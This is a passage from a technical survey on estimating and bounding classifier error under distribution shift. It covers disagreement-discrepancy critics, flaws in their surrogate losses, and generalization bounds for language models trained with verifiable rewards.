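Xie and colleagues proposed a different measure that groups the new images by predicted class and calculates how far apart the groups lie in feature space. On corrupted versions of TinyImageNet, which are again synthetic shifts, it explained 97.0% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 84.7% for the best earlier method that needed no extra training.

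*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting accuracy without labels, including this one and the difference of confidences. It used 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, with shifts including style, background, camera location and demographics. Most methods ranked models and datasets well under synthetic corruption but generally failed on natural shifts. The success of the difference of confidences on ImageNet's natural shifts was therefore not typical of natural shifts.

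*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found a similar limit in language models trained to predict their own accuracy. On other datasets, the models' predictions tracked accuracy only for questions close to the training data. On questions farther from that data, the predictions mostly tracked how consistently a model gave the same answer. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so this kind of confidence may stay high when accuracy falls.

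### Disagreement instead of distance

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace the distance with a search for a plausible way in which the classifier could be wrong. Let Δ(f, h) be the rate at which two classifiers f and h disagree on Q, minus the rate at which they disagree on P. If h is the target function f*, a disagreement is simply an error by f, so

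error on Q = ε + Δ(f, f*).

This lemma is exact, and it follows directly from the definition. To use it without labels from Q, Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with f on inputs from P and disagree with it on inputs from Q. They assume that the critic achieves at least as large a discrepancy as the true target does:

Δ(f, f*) ≤ Δ(f, critic).

If so, then with n_P and n_Q held-out examples from the two distributions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

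error on Q ≤ ε + Δ(f, critic) + √((n_P + 4n_Q) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_P · n_Q)),

where ε and Δ are now the values measured on those examples. For 10,000 examples from each distribution and δ = 1%, the last term is 0.034. With only 68 examples from Q, the size of the smallest test sets in their experiments, it is about 0.19.

The bound resembles Ben-David and colleagues' bound, ε + D + λ. Their D is the largest gap over all pairs of classifiers, but here one member of the pair is always f. This bound also omits λ because it assumes that the target function is the same on P and Q and uses the critic in place of that function.

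In the earlier example, where the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) shift to (1, −1/3) and (−1, 1/3), a classifier f that uses only the second coordinate is wrong on every shifted input. A critic that uses only the first coordinate agrees with f on all the training inputs and disagrees with it on all the shifted ones, so Δ is 1 and the bound is correct.

Halfway through the shift, at (1, 1/3) and (−1, −1/3), f is still always right. But a critic that subtracts the first coordinate from twice the second agrees with f in training and disagrees with it on both new inputs, so the bound is again 1 although the true error is 0. To get a useful bound, we must limit the critic to functions that could plausibly be the true labeling function.

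Rosenfeld and Garg used linear critics on either the network's features or its logits, the scores it computes for each class. There are far fewer logits than features, so a critic on the logits has less freedom. They tested the method on 11 image datasets, with several network architectures and training methods. In this table, coverage is the share of shifts on which the true error did not exceed the predicted error, and the average gap is in percentage points. The table leaves out networks trained to hide the difference between P and Q.

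| Method | Average gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% |
| Share of inputs above a confidence threshold | 6.7 | 30.0% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% |
| Critic on logits, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% |

The confidence methods were closer to the true error on average but usually underestimated it, by more as accuracy fell. The critic on logits almost always gave a valid bound, which stayed non-vacuous even when accuracy dropped by as much as 70 percentage points.

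The assumption should fail when training makes the features of P and Q look alike. If a critic has discrepancy Δ, its disagreements with f can be used to tell the two distributions apart with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. Training that makes the distributions indistinguishable therefore keeps Δ small, even if f makes many mistakes on Q. For networks trained this way, coverage fell to 75% with logits but remained 100% with features.

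Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so "almost provable" is a fair description. Their experiments support the assumption but cannot establish it for a new shift without labels. Its advantage over a general smoothness assumption is that it concerns a single classifier and the actual inputs from Q, and excludes targets that are much more complicated than the critic.

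Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tighten the bound when P and Q overlap. If an input is equally likely under both, disagreeing there raises both disagreement rates equally and leaves Δ unchanged, so training pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree on that input. They train another classifier to distinguish inputs from P and Q, and use it to reduce the reward for disagreeing on inputs from Q that look like inputs from P. On several datasets, this gave tighter bounds and kept coverage reliable.

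In exchange, they assume that f's mistakes in the overlapping region contribute no more to the error on Q than to the error on P. This can fail when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the spam filter that gets every Icelandic message wrong is trained on mail that is 5% Icelandic and deployed on mail that is 50% Icelandic. Icelandic is in the overlapping region because both distributions contain plenty of it, but its contribution to the error rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

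### When the critic is too agreeable

If the critic finds too small a discrepancy, the bound is too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) shows that the usual training losses can make the critic miss part of the discrepancy, even when it has unlimited data and can represent any function.

Suppose an input has density p under P and q under Q. Disagreeing there adds q − p to the discrepancy, so the best critic disagrees wherever q is larger than p. But training needs a smooth loss in place of a count of disagreements. Consider a critic that starts undecided, with equal scores for all K classes. The agreement loss pushes the score of f's class up with strength p(K − 1)/K. The disagreement loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg pushes it down with strength q/2. The critic will therefore disagree only if

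p/q < K/(2K − 2).

The right side is correctly 1 with two classes, but it is 0.56 with ten, so the critic wrongly agrees wherever p/q lies between 0.56 and 1. If a region contains 40% of P and 50% of Q, spread in the same way, the ratio is 0.8 and the critic agrees throughout the region. This makes both the discrepancy and the bound 0.10 too low. If the true target disagrees with f in that region, the true error can exceed the bound. Mishra and Liu's surrogate has the same kind of flaw.

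Marchant and colleagues propose a new disagreement loss, −log(1 − s), where s is the probability that the critic gives to f's class, and present a proof that training with it eventually finds the largest discrepancy. The proof has a gap when there are more than two classes, because the combined loss depends only on s. In the region above, the loss is lowest at s = 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. If the critic gives the other 0.56 to a single class, it disagrees with f. If it spreads the 0.56 evenly over nine classes, each gets about 0.06, so f's class is still the most likely and the critic agrees with f. The loss is the same in both cases. To guarantee the largest discrepancy, the critic would have to choose another class whenever s is below one half.

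Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiments of Rosenfeld and Garg on 130 combinations of shift and model. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them, and its bounds were valid more often. But when the chosen failure probability δ was very small, the bounds from both losses failed at a rate above δ.

They also altered some of the deployment images, within a small limit per pixel, to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. The new loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three losses in every case when half the images were altered, and in 87.5% of cases when none were. They still conclude from these tests that the assumption behind the bound may fail in practice, since even the best critic can have a smaller discrepancy than the true target.

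Disagreement can also be used as an alarm for harmful shifts. If a critic disagrees with f on new inputs more than it could on inputs from P, the shift is probably harmful. The new loss improved this kind of alarm on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With only ten new patients, the chance that the alarm ranked a harmful shift above a harmless sample rose from 82% to 91%. The alarm doesn't bound the error, but it can show when a guarantee based on P is no longer relevant.

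### Measuring the error on the new distribution

If labels from Q are available, they give a much simpler guarantee. With 1,000 labelled examples from Q, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error on Q by the measured error rate plus 0.039, with 95% confidence. This bound does not assume smoothness or overlap, and it does not use a distance between distributions.

Recent bounds for language models use this approach when the prompts change. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems and a program checks the answers, for example by running tests on its code. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give the first non-vacuous bounds for billion-parameter models trained in this way. Their main theorem concerns new prompts from the training distribution. If C is the number of bits needed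 to describe what training changed, and m is the number of training prompts, the main penalty is about

√((C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / (2m)).

A small C therefore gives a tight bound. The researchers first trained a large set of adjustments to a model with 4 billion parameters, then trained a second version with only 3,984 adjustable numbers to imitate the result. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five values. For mathematics, C was 7,726 bits and m was 456,285, which gives a penalty of 7.7 percentage points for δ = 5%. Checking only a sample of problems and answers adds about 3 points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy.

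Their extension to shifted prompts relies entirely on rewards measured on the new distribution. For m′ new prompts and n′ answers to each, it guarantees that

accuracy on Q ≥ measured accuracy on Q − (1 + 1/√n′) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m′)).

This bound is Hoeffding's inequality applied to a test on Q, so it holds whatever data the model was trained on, provided the model is chosen without using the new test prompts. It doesn't involve C, the accuracy on P, or any distance between P and Q. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the margin is 2.4 points.

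Zhu and colleagues took models trained in each of the four areas and tested them on the other three. They describe all twelve guarantees as non-vacuous, and nine exceeded the accuracy of the model before training. The model trained on mathematics gained the most, with a guarantee for general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. But one guarantee for database queries was only 4.7% accuracy, so "non-vacuous" there means little more than "above zero". These results measure transfer after the fact, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail under a shift if there are no labelled data from the new domain.

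This may not be a serious limitation for tasks with an automatic checker, which can easily label the new prompts once they are available. It matters more when experts must judge each answer, or when a guarantee is needed before anyone has seen an input from Q.

Measuring the error on Q can also make the basic bound more useful. The proof needs only the average error on some reference distribution, which doesn't have to be the training distribution P. We can therefore replace P with the most recent distribution on which we measured the error, so that W1 covers only the drift since then. For the two sigmoids, whose slopes add up to 5, suppose the readings drift by 0.05 a month and each new measurement again gives an error of about 0.02. After four months without a new measurement, the bound is 0.02 + 5 × 0.20 = 1.02, which is vacuous. With a measurement every month, it never exceeds 0.02 +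 5 × 0.05 = 0.27, plus the sampling margin.
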